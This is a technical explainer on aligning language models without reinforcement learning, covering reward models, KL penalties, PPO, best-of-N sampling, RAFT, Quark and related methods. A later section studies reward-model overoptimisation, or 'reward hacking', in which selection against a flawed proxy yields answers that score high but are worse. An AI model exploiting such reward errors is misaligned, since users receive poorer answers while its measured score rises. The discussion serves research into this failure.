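# Aligning language models with human feedback without reinforcement learning: best-of-N sampling, RAFT, Quark, Chain of Hindsight and Self-Align

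## Preference data, reward models and the step these methods leave out

Aligning a language model with human feedback means training it, after it has learned to predict text, to give answers that people prefer. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score any answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

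Reinforcement learning is the awkward step in the standard procedure, and between 2020 and 2023 researchers published several methods that omit it, including best-of-N sampling, RAFT, Quark, Chain of Hindsight and Self-Align. Each keeps some parts of the standard procedure and replaces others, so this section describes that procedure first.

### Probabilities over answers, and supervised fine-tuning

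A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each given the text before it. For example, an answer whose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9 has probability 0.18. The model writes by drawing one token at a time from these probabilities, so the same prompt can produce many different answers. Researchers therefore treat the model as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, which they call the policy, a term from reinforcement learning.

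To keep the arithmetic simple, this example uses a prompt with only four possible answers, A, B, C and D, which the model gives with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Real prompts have too many possible answers to list.

The simplest way to change these numbers is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to write answers and do other labelling, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with example answers. The resulting model usually serves as the reference model, which is the starting point for the next stage and the baseline for measuring later change.

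Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that supervised fine-tuning is limited because good written answers are slow and expensive to collect, and because qualities such as tone or harmlessness seldom come down to one correct answer that a model could copy. People find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write an ideal one, which is the reason for preference data. RAFT, Quark, Chain of Hindsight and Self-Align still train the model to predict text, as supervised fine-tuning does, and differ mainly in which text they give it.

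### Preference pairs and the reward model

A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that records which answer a person preferred. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a public dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected. A user wants their girlfriend to cook more. The preferred answer suggests telling her how much the user appreciates the effort that goes into a meal, while the rejected one asks vaguely whether the user has considered "more harmonious interactions". Neither answer is strictly correct. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the label shows only that a person preferred one answer to the other, and both may be wrong.

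Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by asking each labeler to rank between four and nine answers at once. A ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so about 33,000 prompts yielded many comparisons. Labelers agreed with one another on about 73% of them. Many later projects have asked for graded judgements, such as a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert, developers commonly reduce these to a plain preferred-or-not label before training. Lambert puts the cost of a small contract with a data company at around half a million dollars, and says many teams new to RLHF skip human labels altogether and have another AI model compare the answers. Labelers also have biases, such as favouring long or flattering answers, and a model trained on their choices can learn these.

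The next step turns the pairs into a score. Developers take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next token and put in its place a layer that outputs a single number, the reward. To fit this reward model they need a rule that connects rewards to choices, and the standard one is the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives the probability that a person prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ for a prompt $x$:

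$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Suppose the four answers A, B, C and D have rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3. The formula then predicts that people will prefer D to C 73% of the time, and D to A 95% of the time. Training adjusts the rewards to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so it is largest when the model is confident and wrong. If a labeler preferred D to A and the model scores the two equally, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the model scores D three points higher than A, and rises to 3.05 if it scores A three points higher than D.

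The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding ten points to every answer's reward would not change the predicted preferences, so a reward of 2 has no meaning by itself. Ouyang and colleagues chose a zero point by shifting the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. Best-of-N, RAFT and Quark mostly avoid the issue because they use the reward only to rank answers.

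The InstructGPT reward models predicted about 72% of the choices made by labelers whose data they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other labelers. Dong and colleagues reached about 75% with a different model and dataset. This accuracy is respectable given how often labelers disagree with each other, but the reward models are still wrong about a quarter of the time or more. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore treat the score as a proxy reward, which stands in for the true quality of an answer. They found that optimizing too strongly for the proxy eventually lowers true quality.

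### What the reinforcement learning step optimises

With a reward for every answer, the obvious aim is to make the average reward as high as possible. In the four-answer example the reference model's average is 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.0. A policy that always answered D would score 3. But a policy that chases reward without limit drifts into answers unlike anything the reward model saw in training, where its scores are least reliable, and it loses all variety. RLHF therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

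$$\text{objective} = \text{expected reward} - \beta \times \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here π is the new policy, π_ref is the reference model, and β is a number that the developer chooses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

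The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. An unchanged policy has a divergence of 0. A policy that always answers D, which the reference model gives one time in ten, has a divergence of log 10, or 2.3 nats. If β is 1, its objective is 3 − 2.3 = 0.7, which is lower than the reference model's 1.0.

The best policy lies in between. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives its exact form, which multiplies the reference probability of each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the total so that the probabilities add up to 1. For β = 1 the result is as follows.

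| Answer | Reward | Probability under the reference model | Probability under the best policy (β = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.09 |
| B | 1 | 0.3 | 0.17 |
| C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.31 |
| D | 3 | 0.1 | 0.43 |

The average reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08, at a divergence of 0.54 nats, and the objective is 1.55. A smaller β would shift more probability to D.

This takes a minute with a calculator for four answers, but a real model would require summing over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too many. Developers also can't use ordinary gradient descent directly through the reward model, because the policy outputs discrete tokens, and gradients can't pass through them from the score back to the parameters. Reinforcement learning gets around both problems by trial and error.

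### What PPO needs

Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which was the standard algorithm for some years. *OPPO* (2025) describes one PPO training step. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the answers. The reference model computes its own probabilities for the same text, which the software uses to calculate the KL penalty. A fourth network, the value model, estimates how much reward to expect. The update then depends on the advantage, which is the difference between the reward an answer received and the value model's estimate.

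In the example, ignoring the penalty, the expected reward is 1.0. If the policy draws C, which has a reward of 2, the advantage is +1 and the update makes C more likely. Drawing A gives an advantage of −1, so the update makes A less likely. This is the policy-gradient step. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, and a typical run repeats the whole cycle hundreds of times.

The first burden is memory. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a "Four-Model Bottleneck" and puts the combined size of the models at close to four times that of the policy. That figure assumes that the reward and value models are as large as the policy, but they can be smaller. Ouyang and colleagues used 6-billion-parameter reward models for every policy size and started the value model from the reward model's weights, so with their 175-billion-parameter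 policy, the four models still came to about twice the policy's size.

Sampling is also slow, because the policy has to generate new answers at every step and a few long ones can delay the whole batch. PPO needs careful tuning too. Liu, Shi and Sun particularly mention the strength of the KL penalty, which can noticeably change how the finished model behaves.

These burdens are the stated motive for most of the alternatives. Dong and colleagues cite the four models and PPO's instability. Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022), in *Quark*, object to the extra networks, which they say often double the number of parameters to train, and to reinforcement learning's sensitivity to noisy rewards. Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023), in *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, add that the reward model may be wrong. These researchers have some reason to stress the faults of the method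 they want to replace, and Ouyang and colleagues did get PPO to work at 175 billion parameters, but the complaints are specific and agree with each other.

The objection about memory is weaker now. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes how a newer algorithm called GRPO drops the value model and compares each answer with others sampled for the same prompt. When a simple rule can check the answer, as in mathematics, GRPO doesn't need a reward model either, which leaves only the policy and the reference model. For open-ended requests, where quality is a matter of preference, something still has to score the answers. GRPO also still needs to sample answers during training.

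### Selecting and conditioning

The five methods rest on two ideas, selection and conditioning. Selection means sampling several answers and keeping only those with a high reward. If two draws from the example give A and C, selection keeps C. Conditioning means putting a rating or a rule into the model's input. A model trained on many answers labelled "good" and "bad" can learn what tends to follow each label, and a user can then ask for a good answer.

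| Method | Idea | What happens | Source of feedback in early tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N | Selecting | Sample N answers and return the one with the highest reward; no training of the policy | Reward model fitted to human preference pairs |
| RAFT | Selecting | Sample N answers, fine-tune on the best, repeat | Reward model fitted to human preference pairs |
| Quark | Conditioning | Label each sample with its reward bin, fine-tune on all of them, then ask for the top bin | Automatic scores, such as toxicity |
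| Chain of Hindsight | Conditioning | Fine-tune on texts that contain a worse and a better answer with a verbal rating of each, then ask for a good one | Human preference pairs, with no reward model |
| Self-Align | Conditioning | Let the model answer with written principles in its prompt, then fine-tune it on those answers without the principles | Principles and a few worked examples |

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues proposed, trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its loss raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, relative to the reference model. This contrastive loss puts DPO outside the family, because the five methods either leave the policy unchanged or train it by making chosen text more likely, with no term that lowers the probability of rejected answers.

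None of the five methods uses a policy-gradient step, but "without reinforcement learning" is still a loose label for them. Lu and colleagues call Quark a reinforcement learning algorithm, and RAFT's loop of sampling, scoring and training looks much like one.

The term "human feedback" is also used loosely. In Quark's toxicity tests, the reward came from the Perspective API, a Google service that rates how rude a text is. In its sentiment tests, the reward came from a sentiment classifier. Human judges compared some of the outputs afterwards, but the reward did not come from human preferences. These tests are therefore better evidence that Quark can raise a given score than that it can learn what people want.

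Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) had a different aim when they introduced Self-Align in *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision*. They wanted to reduce human labour, because they saw its cost and uneven quality as the main obstacle. They used no preference pairs. Their human input was 195 starting prompts, 16 principles and five worked examples, which came to under 300 lines of text. By their count, InstructGPT used some 77,000 annotations. The researchers devised the principles themselves, so the principles reflect the preferences of a very small group.

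## Best-of-N sampling: answer several times and keep the best

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest of the five methods, because it leaves the language model's weights unchanged and acts only when someone uses the model. For each prompt, the system does the following:

1. It draws N answers from the reference model, each independently of the others.
2. It scores every answer with the reward model.
3. It returns the answer with the highest score and discards the rest.

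Developers still have to collect preference pairs and train a reward model, but they can skip the reinforcement learning that normally follows. N is the only setting they have to choose, and they can change it at any time. Older papers also call the method reranking or rejection sampling, and Gao and colleagues treat the three names as equivalent.

Best-of-N uses the rewards only to rank answers, so doubling every reward would not change which answer it picks. In PPO, doubling the rewards would halve the effective strength of the KL penalty.

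### How selection changes the probabilities

Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers users receive, so researchers treat it as a policy of its own. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues derive the policy's exact form in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2025), assuming that no two answers have the same reward.

Let F(y) be the probability that a single draw from the reference model scores no higher than answer y. The best of N draws scores no higher than y only if all N of them do, and since the draws are independent, this has probability F(y) to the power N. To get the probability of y itself, subtract the probability that all N draws score strictly lower:

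$$\pi_N(y \mid x) = F(y)^N - F^-(y)^N$$

Here F⁻(y) is the probability that a single draw scores strictly lower than y. The calculation below uses N = 4 and the four answers A, B, C and D, with rewards 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| Answer | Probability under the reference model | F | F to the power 4 | Probability under best-of-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.240 | 0.214 |
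| C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.416 |
| D | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.344 |

The worst answer, A, goes from the most common to the rarest, because it is now chosen only when all four draws produce it. The mean reward rises from 1.0 to 2.08. D is still less common than C, because about two-thirds of the time none of the four draws produces D.

### The win rate against a single draw

Best-of-N beats a single answer from the same model with probability N/(N + 1), which is 80% for N = 4 and 98.5% for N = 64. If we draw N + 1 answers and give N to best-of-N and one to the reference model, each answer is equally likely to be the best, so the reference model has the best one with probability only 1/(N + 1).

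This figure is exact if rewards vary continuously, so that ties never happen. Real models sometimes produce the same answer twice. Beirami and colleagues prove that N/(N + 1) is then an upper limit on the win rate, counting a tie as half a win. In the four-answer example, the true win rate is 78%.

This calculation uses the same reward model to pick the answer and to judge it. People may disagree with the model's scores, so their preference for best-of-N answers is usually much weaker than the formula suggests.

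### How far the policy moves from the reference model

In 2020, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave a formula for the KL divergence between best-of-N and the reference model:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

Researchers used this formula for years to compare best-of-N with reinforcement learning. It is convenient because it depends only on N and requires no measurements.

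The derivation places every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 by its rank, so that an answer at 0.9 scores higher than 90% of what the reference model writes. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere on this scale, which means that its density is 1 throughout. The best of N draws lands at or below a point u with probability $u^N$, so its density is $N u^{N-1}$. The divergence between the two is then

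$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This argument wrongly treats every point on the scale as a different answer. In the example, D has probability 0.1, so it covers the stretch from 0.9 to 1. Selection favours the top of that stretch over the bottom, and the formula counts this difference even though the answer is D throughout. Beirami and colleagues showed that the formula can therefore overstate the true divergence but never understate it. For best-of-4 in the example, the formula gives 0.64 nats and the true value is 0.59. The best policy for β = 1 has the same mean reward of 2.08 at 0.54 nats, so best-of-4 comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and divergence here.

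The error can be much larger. Suppose a model answers only "yes" or "no", each half the time, and the reward model scores "yes" higher. Best-of-N returns "no" with probability $1/2^N$, so as N grows, the policy approaches one that always answers "yes". Its divergence from the original model therefore never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula keeps growing with N and gives 3.17 nats at N = 64.

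Beirami and colleagues also worked out when the formula is accurate. If no single answer has a probability above δ, the error is at most 2N(N − 1)δ, which is small when N draws are unlikely to contain the same answer twice. Long, open-ended answers usually meet this condition at ordinary values of N, but short factual ones often don't. When the researchers asked Gemma 9B, a small Google model, "What is the capital of France?", the formula's value was already clearly too high at an N of about 20.

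The paper proposes a replacement formula that also uses the probability the reference model gave to the returned answer. Its value is never higher than the old formula's and was close to the true divergence in the paper's numerical tests, although it varies from one run to the next. The paper's result also means that earlier comparisons based on the old formula were, if anything, unfair to best-of-N, because they overstated how far it had moved from the reference model.

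### Early evidence from summaries and web answers

Stiennon and colleagues trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. They used PPO for their main results and best-of-N as a simple way to test different measures of quality. For each post they drew up to 2,048 summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter supervised model, kept the one that scored highest on a given measure, and had people compare the results. One measure was ROUGE, an older metric based on the words a summary shares with one written by a person. As N grew, choosing by ROUGE stopped improving the summaries sooner than choosing by a reward model did, and at a much lower quality.

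The same project made an early comparison between best-of-N and reinforcement learning with PPO. At equal average reward, people judged the two methods' summaries to be of similar quality, but the PPO policy had moved further from the supervised model. Stiennon and colleagues mention this in an appendix without the underlying numbers, so it is only preliminary evidence. They also called best-of-N inefficient and didn't propose it for use in a finished product.

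In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave best-of-N a more prominent role. They fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web through a text-only browser and write answers with references. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. They collected about 6,000 demonstrations of people doing the task and 21,500 comparisons between answers. They first trained a supervised model on the demonstrations, then tried to improve it with PPO and with best-of-N, using the same reward model for both.

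With 175-billion-parameter models, people preferred best-of-64 answers to the supervised model's answers 68% of the time, compared with 58% for the PPO-trained model's answers. Applying best-of-N to the PPO-trained model was little better than best-of-N alone. The best-of-64 system became the team's main result, and people preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time.

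Best-of-64 used 64 times as much computation per question as the PPO model, which Nakano and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its lead. Some of their other reasons are specific to the project. Web searches are unpredictable, so it helps to try many and judge them afterwards. The reward model's training data came mostly from the supervised model and from best-of-N, which may have made its scores more reliable for best-of-N than for PPO. PPO also needed careful tuning. Tuning the supervised model more carefully closed much of the gap that the team had first seen between it and PPO. The result shows that best-of-N was a strong method for this task given enough computation, but it is weaker evidence about which method makes better use of a fixed amount. When computation per question was limited, the team did find some benefit from PPO.

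The 68% is also far below the 98.5% that N/(N + 1) gives for N = 64. Part of the gap comes from errors in the reward model. People also disagree with each other, so even a clearly better answer doesn't win every comparison.

Nakano and colleagues also introduced a way to measure best-of-N at many values of N without drawing new samples for each, which Gao and colleagues later used. They drew one large set of answers and averaged the quality of the highest-scoring answer over every subset of size N. For example, four answers form six pairs. The top answer scores higher in three of these pairs, the second in two, the third in one and the last in none. The estimated expected quality of best-of-2 is therefore 3/6 of the first answer's quality, plus 2/6 of the second's and 1/6 of the third's. A second reward model, trained on separate data, supplied the quality scores, and its predictions matched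 human preferences well up to N = 64.

### What each answer costs

Best-of-N moves the computation needed for alignment from training to use. For every query, the system generates and scores N answers, then discards all but one. PPO takes a lot of computation, but only during training. Stiennon and colleagues needed about 320 GPU-days to train their model of 6.7 billion parameters with PPO. If generating and scoring one answer took one GPU-second, best-of-64 would use that much extra computation after about 440,000 queries, which a popular service could receive in a day. One way to avoid this is to train the model to imitate its own best answers, as RAFT does.

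Increasing N need not make the wait for an answer much longer, since a system with enough hardware can generate all N answers in parallel. Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*, could fit 120 answers at once on a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory, so best-of-480 took either four such processors or four times as long. A batch also isn't finished until its longest answer is, and larger batches are more likely to contain a very long one.

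Meanwhile, the gains from extra answers shrink. The third column of the table below shows the average reward of the returned answer, in standard deviations above the mean, if the rewards for a prompt follow a bell curve.

| N | Win rate against a single draw, as judged by the reward model | Average reward of the returned answer | KL divergence by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
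| 4 | 80% | 1.0 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 94% | 1.8 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 98.5% | 2.3 | 3.17 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 3.2 | 5.91 |

Keeping the best of four answers raises the reward by one standard deviation. Going from 64 answers to 1,000 raises it by less than that and takes almost 16 times the work.

Tests with an outside judge show the same pattern. Sun, Haider and colleagues ran best-of-N on three models with seven or eight billion parameters and had GPT-4-Turbo compare the results with those of best-of-120. On average, best-of-480 won 57% of the comparisons and best-of-3,840 won 63%. By the reward model's own scores, best-of-3,840 should win about 97%. The gain was smallest for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the only one of the three that its developer had already trained to follow instructions, with best-of-3,840 winning 53% of the comparisons.

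A larger model may therefore be a better use of the same computation. Nakano and colleagues found that a moderate amount of sampling was usually worthwhile. The efficient combinations were best-of-4 for their 760-million-parameter model, best-of-16 for the 13-billion-parameter model, and best-of-64 for the 175-billion-parameter model.

### Why the samples have to differ

Selection can only help if the answers differ in quality. Developers control the variety with a setting called temperature, which makes the choice of each token more or less random. At a temperature of 0, the model always picks the most probable token, so all N answers are the same. If the temperature is too high, the average answer gets worse. Nakano and colleagues chose 0.8 after human evaluations.

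Too little variety may also explain why combining PPO with best-of-N gave disappointing results in WebGPT. Reinforcement learning concentrates the policy on fewer answers, so best-of-N has less to choose from. Nakano and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason. Another possible reason is that both methods were already exploiting the same reward model.

Best-of-N also can't return an answer that the reference model never writes, and it rarely finds one that the model seldom writes. If the only good answer has a probability of one in 10,000, best-of-N needs about 6,900 samples for an even chance of finding it. The method therefore works better for a model that sometimes gives good answers than for one that doesn't know how to do the task.

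### Stopping weak answers early

Many of the N answers look poor after a few sentences, and finishing them wastes computation. Speculative Rejection, a method by Sun, Haider and colleagues, stops such answers early. The system starts far more answers than the processor's memory could hold at full length. When the memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the unfinished answers and the system drops the worst ones, for example the lower half. The rest continue until memory runs short again, and the process repeats. The system then returns the best finished answer.

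This works only if early scores predict final ones. In one example, the researchers generated 1,000 answers to a single prompt and scored each after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores were clearly correlated. Knowing the final scores, the researchers could have set a cutoff at 256 tokens that kept the best-scoring answer and saved about 85% of the tokens. A real system has to guess the cutoff and will sometimes drop an answer that scores poorly early but well at the end, especially since developers normally train reward models on complete answers.

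In the main test, Speculative Rejection on one processor reached the same reward as ordinary best-of-N on 16 to 32 processors, in a similar amount of time. GPT-4-Turbo rated its answers better than those of best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons, slightly above the 63% that best-of-3,840 achieved against the same baseline. Some of the speed advantage may come from software, because the researchers wrote an efficient program for their own method but ran best-of-N with a standard library function. The improvement was smaller for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, whose shorter answers leave fewer chances to drop the weak ones.

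### Choosing N separately for each prompt

Another approach is to stop sampling once an answer is good enough, most simply by drawing one answer at a time until the reward passes a threshold. Beirami and colleagues call this rewind-and-repeat and compare it with best-of-N. If the top quarter of answers pass the threshold, the system needs four draws on average, the same number as best-of-4, but its win rate against a single draw is 87.5% instead of 80%. The divergence is also higher, at 1.39 nats instead of 0.64. Best-of-10 has about the same divergence and a win rate of 91%, so rewind-and-repeat achieves more reward for the same computation, while best-of-N achieves more for the same change to the policy.

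The threshold is hard to set because reward scores aren't comparable across prompts, and drawing answers one by one is slow. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a compromise in which the system draws answers in small batches and stops when the best so far passes a threshold. If no answer passes, the system can decline to respond.

Jacobson, Xie and Frazier (2026), in *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N*, limit the process to two batches and decide on the second by weighing its expected benefit against its cost. They measure each reward by its rank among the answers the model could give to that prompt, on the same scale from 0 to 1 as in the KL derivation. If the best answer in the first batch has rank u, then drawing N₂ more answers raises the expected rank by

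$$(1-u) - \frac{1 - u^{N_2+1}}{N_2+1}$$

If the best answer so far is average, with a rank of 0.5, four more draws would raise the expected rank by 0.31. If its rank is already 0.9, the same four draws would add only 0.02, so the system should probably stop. It can't know the true rank after a few draws, so it estimates the rank with a statistical model fitted to other prompts.

The decision to draw another batch also takes waiting time into account. If the first batch was slow, perhaps because the server was busy, the second probably will be too, so the system draws it only if the expected gain is larger. In simulations, Jacobson and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary best-of-N while using less sampling and waiting time combined. The savings from taking speed into account were largest when server speed varied a lot. They assumed that few of the server's other users would follow the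 same policy, since otherwise everyone's stopping decisions would affect the load.

Varying N by prompt can save more samples on harder problems than on easier ones, although the usual reason for doing it is that easy prompts should need fewer samples. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) tested a controller that chose how many samples to draw for each mathematics problem, up to eight. The controller saved more samples on MATH, a set of competition problems, than on GSM8K, a set of easier school-level problems, where it mostly drew close to eight.

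## Best-of-N when the reward model is wrong

Best-of-N also picks out answers that the reward model overrates, but the four-answer example had none. Suppose the model can also give a fifth answer, E, with probability 0.01, which is taken from A's probability. The reward model gives E a score of 5, higher than any other answer, but E's true reward is −5. The two rewards still agree for A, B, C and D.

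Best-of-N now returns E whenever at least one of the N draws produces it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$.

| N | Chance of returning E | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 4% | 2.20 | 1.81 |
| 8 | 8% | 2.71 | 1.94 |
| 16 | 15% | 3.14 | 1.65 |
| 64 | 47% | 3.95 | −0.80 |

The proxy reward rises throughout the table. The true reward peaks at N = 7 or 8, and by N = 64 users would be better off with a single answer. This is overoptimisation, also called reward hacking, in which a higher proxy reward brings a lower true reward past some point.

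An ordinary accuracy test would hardly detect the problem. The reward model misranks two randomly drawn answers only when exactly one of them is E, which happens 2% of the time. It therefore ranks about 98% of pairs correctly, but best-of-64 still returns E almost half the time.

### The gold-model experiment

Measuring overoptimisation with human judges is expensive, because every point on the curve needs many new comparisons. Gao and colleagues instead used the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as a "gold" model, treating its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of these labels. Then they used each proxy to choose the best of N answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, and scored the chosen answers with the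 gold model.

The gold score first rose and then fell, and a simple formula fitted the curve:

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

R is the gain in gold reward over a single draw, and the KL divergence comes from the usual formula for best-of-N. The number α sets how fast the reward rises at first, and β sets how soon the reward model's errors offset that rise. This β is not the strength of a KL penalty. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. For example, if the gain peaks at N = 10, where the divergence is 1.4 nats, it returns to zero at 5.6 nats, when N is about 740.

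Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results only up to N = 1,000. They then extended the experiment to N = 60,000, about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the new results well. This makes the formula more convincing than one fitted after the fact.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more selection. More training data also helped, but only beyond about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Collecting four times as many comparisons clearly helped, but training four times on the same ones made no difference. A larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less from selection because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

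The curve is smooth only when averaged over many prompts. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy of 12 million parameters returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 and best-of-1,000 returned a sentence about tornadoes, which the proxy scored much higher than "A sponge" and the gold model scored much lower. Best-of-30,000 returned a sentence about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly higher than "A sponge".

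Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to errors the reward model makes on answers unlike those in its training data. Stronger selection favours such answers, and the patterns that the model learned may no longer hold for them. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the model may go on rewarding length after it has stopped helping. The researchers had seen optimised policies write very long answers to questions that called for short ones. Random errors alone would reduce the gain from selection but would not make the gold score fall. Suppose that the proxy reward equals the true reward plus independent noise, and that the true reward and the noise follow bell curves of the same width. An answer that scores two points above average is then, on average, only one point better than average, but a higher score still predicts a better answer.

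The experiment measures the gap between two reward models but not the further gap between labels and what people want, so real overoptimisation could be worse. The gold and proxy models also share an architecture and may share some mistakes, which the gold score would not penalise.

### PPO against the same reward models

Gao and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against the same proxies. The gold score again rose and then fell, but both improvement and overoptimisation took far more KL divergence with PPO than with best-of-N. The divergence of best-of-N grows only with the logarithm of N. Each PPO update builds on the last, so without a KL penalty the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may have no effect on reward. They concluded that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimised against a reward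 model.

PPO and best-of-N looked much more alike when the researchers plotted gold reward against proxy reward. At first, PPO gained less gold reward than best-of-N for the same increase in proxy reward, but its gold reward later reached a higher peak. Avoiding reinforcement learning therefore does not protect against a faulty reward model.

A KL penalty didn't help PPO much in this experiment either. It affected the gold score in the same way as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

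### How much selection the preference data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ \mathrm{KL})}$$

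where KL is the divergence that the developer allows. The argument treats each possible answer as having an independent true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and it puts two separate limits on the gain.

The first limit comes from the divergence. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards gets the average reward. If a new policy differs from it by at most KL nats, a standard inequality from information theory shows that for any positive number t,

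$$\text{gain} \le \frac{\mathrm{KL}}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The value of t that makes the right-hand side smallest gives a limit of $\sigma\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$.

The second limit comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the developer learns nothing about any others. Only a fraction p of these answers are relevant to a given prompt. At best, a policy picks the best of the roughly 2pM relevant answers, and the best of n draws from a bell curve is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$ above the mean. The gain therefore can't exceed about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$, however much divergence the developer allows. Aouad and colleagues also show how to choose comparisons so that the gain is within a constant factor of these limits, even when the labels are noisy.

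They tested the law with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, ran best-of-N with each proxy on 128 new prompts, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward at any N. A straight line in $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in these maximum rewards. With noisy labels, about a third of which differed from the clean ones, it accounted for about 95% to 96%.

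The experiment clearly rules out growth as fast as $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy with clean labels, a line in $\sqrt{M}$ explained only 80% of the variation and a line in M only 57%. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over plain $\log M$ is weaker. They explained 99.2% and 99.0%, and $\log M$ fit slightly better when the labels were noisy. The advantage of $\sqrt{\log M}$ was clearer for the larger proxies. Either way, the returns diminish quickly. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

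The proof explains the result only loosely. It assumes that comparisons give no information about answers they don't include, and in the experiment the comparisons included none of the test answers. The proxies did well because they had learned general patterns, which the proof represents only through the fraction p.

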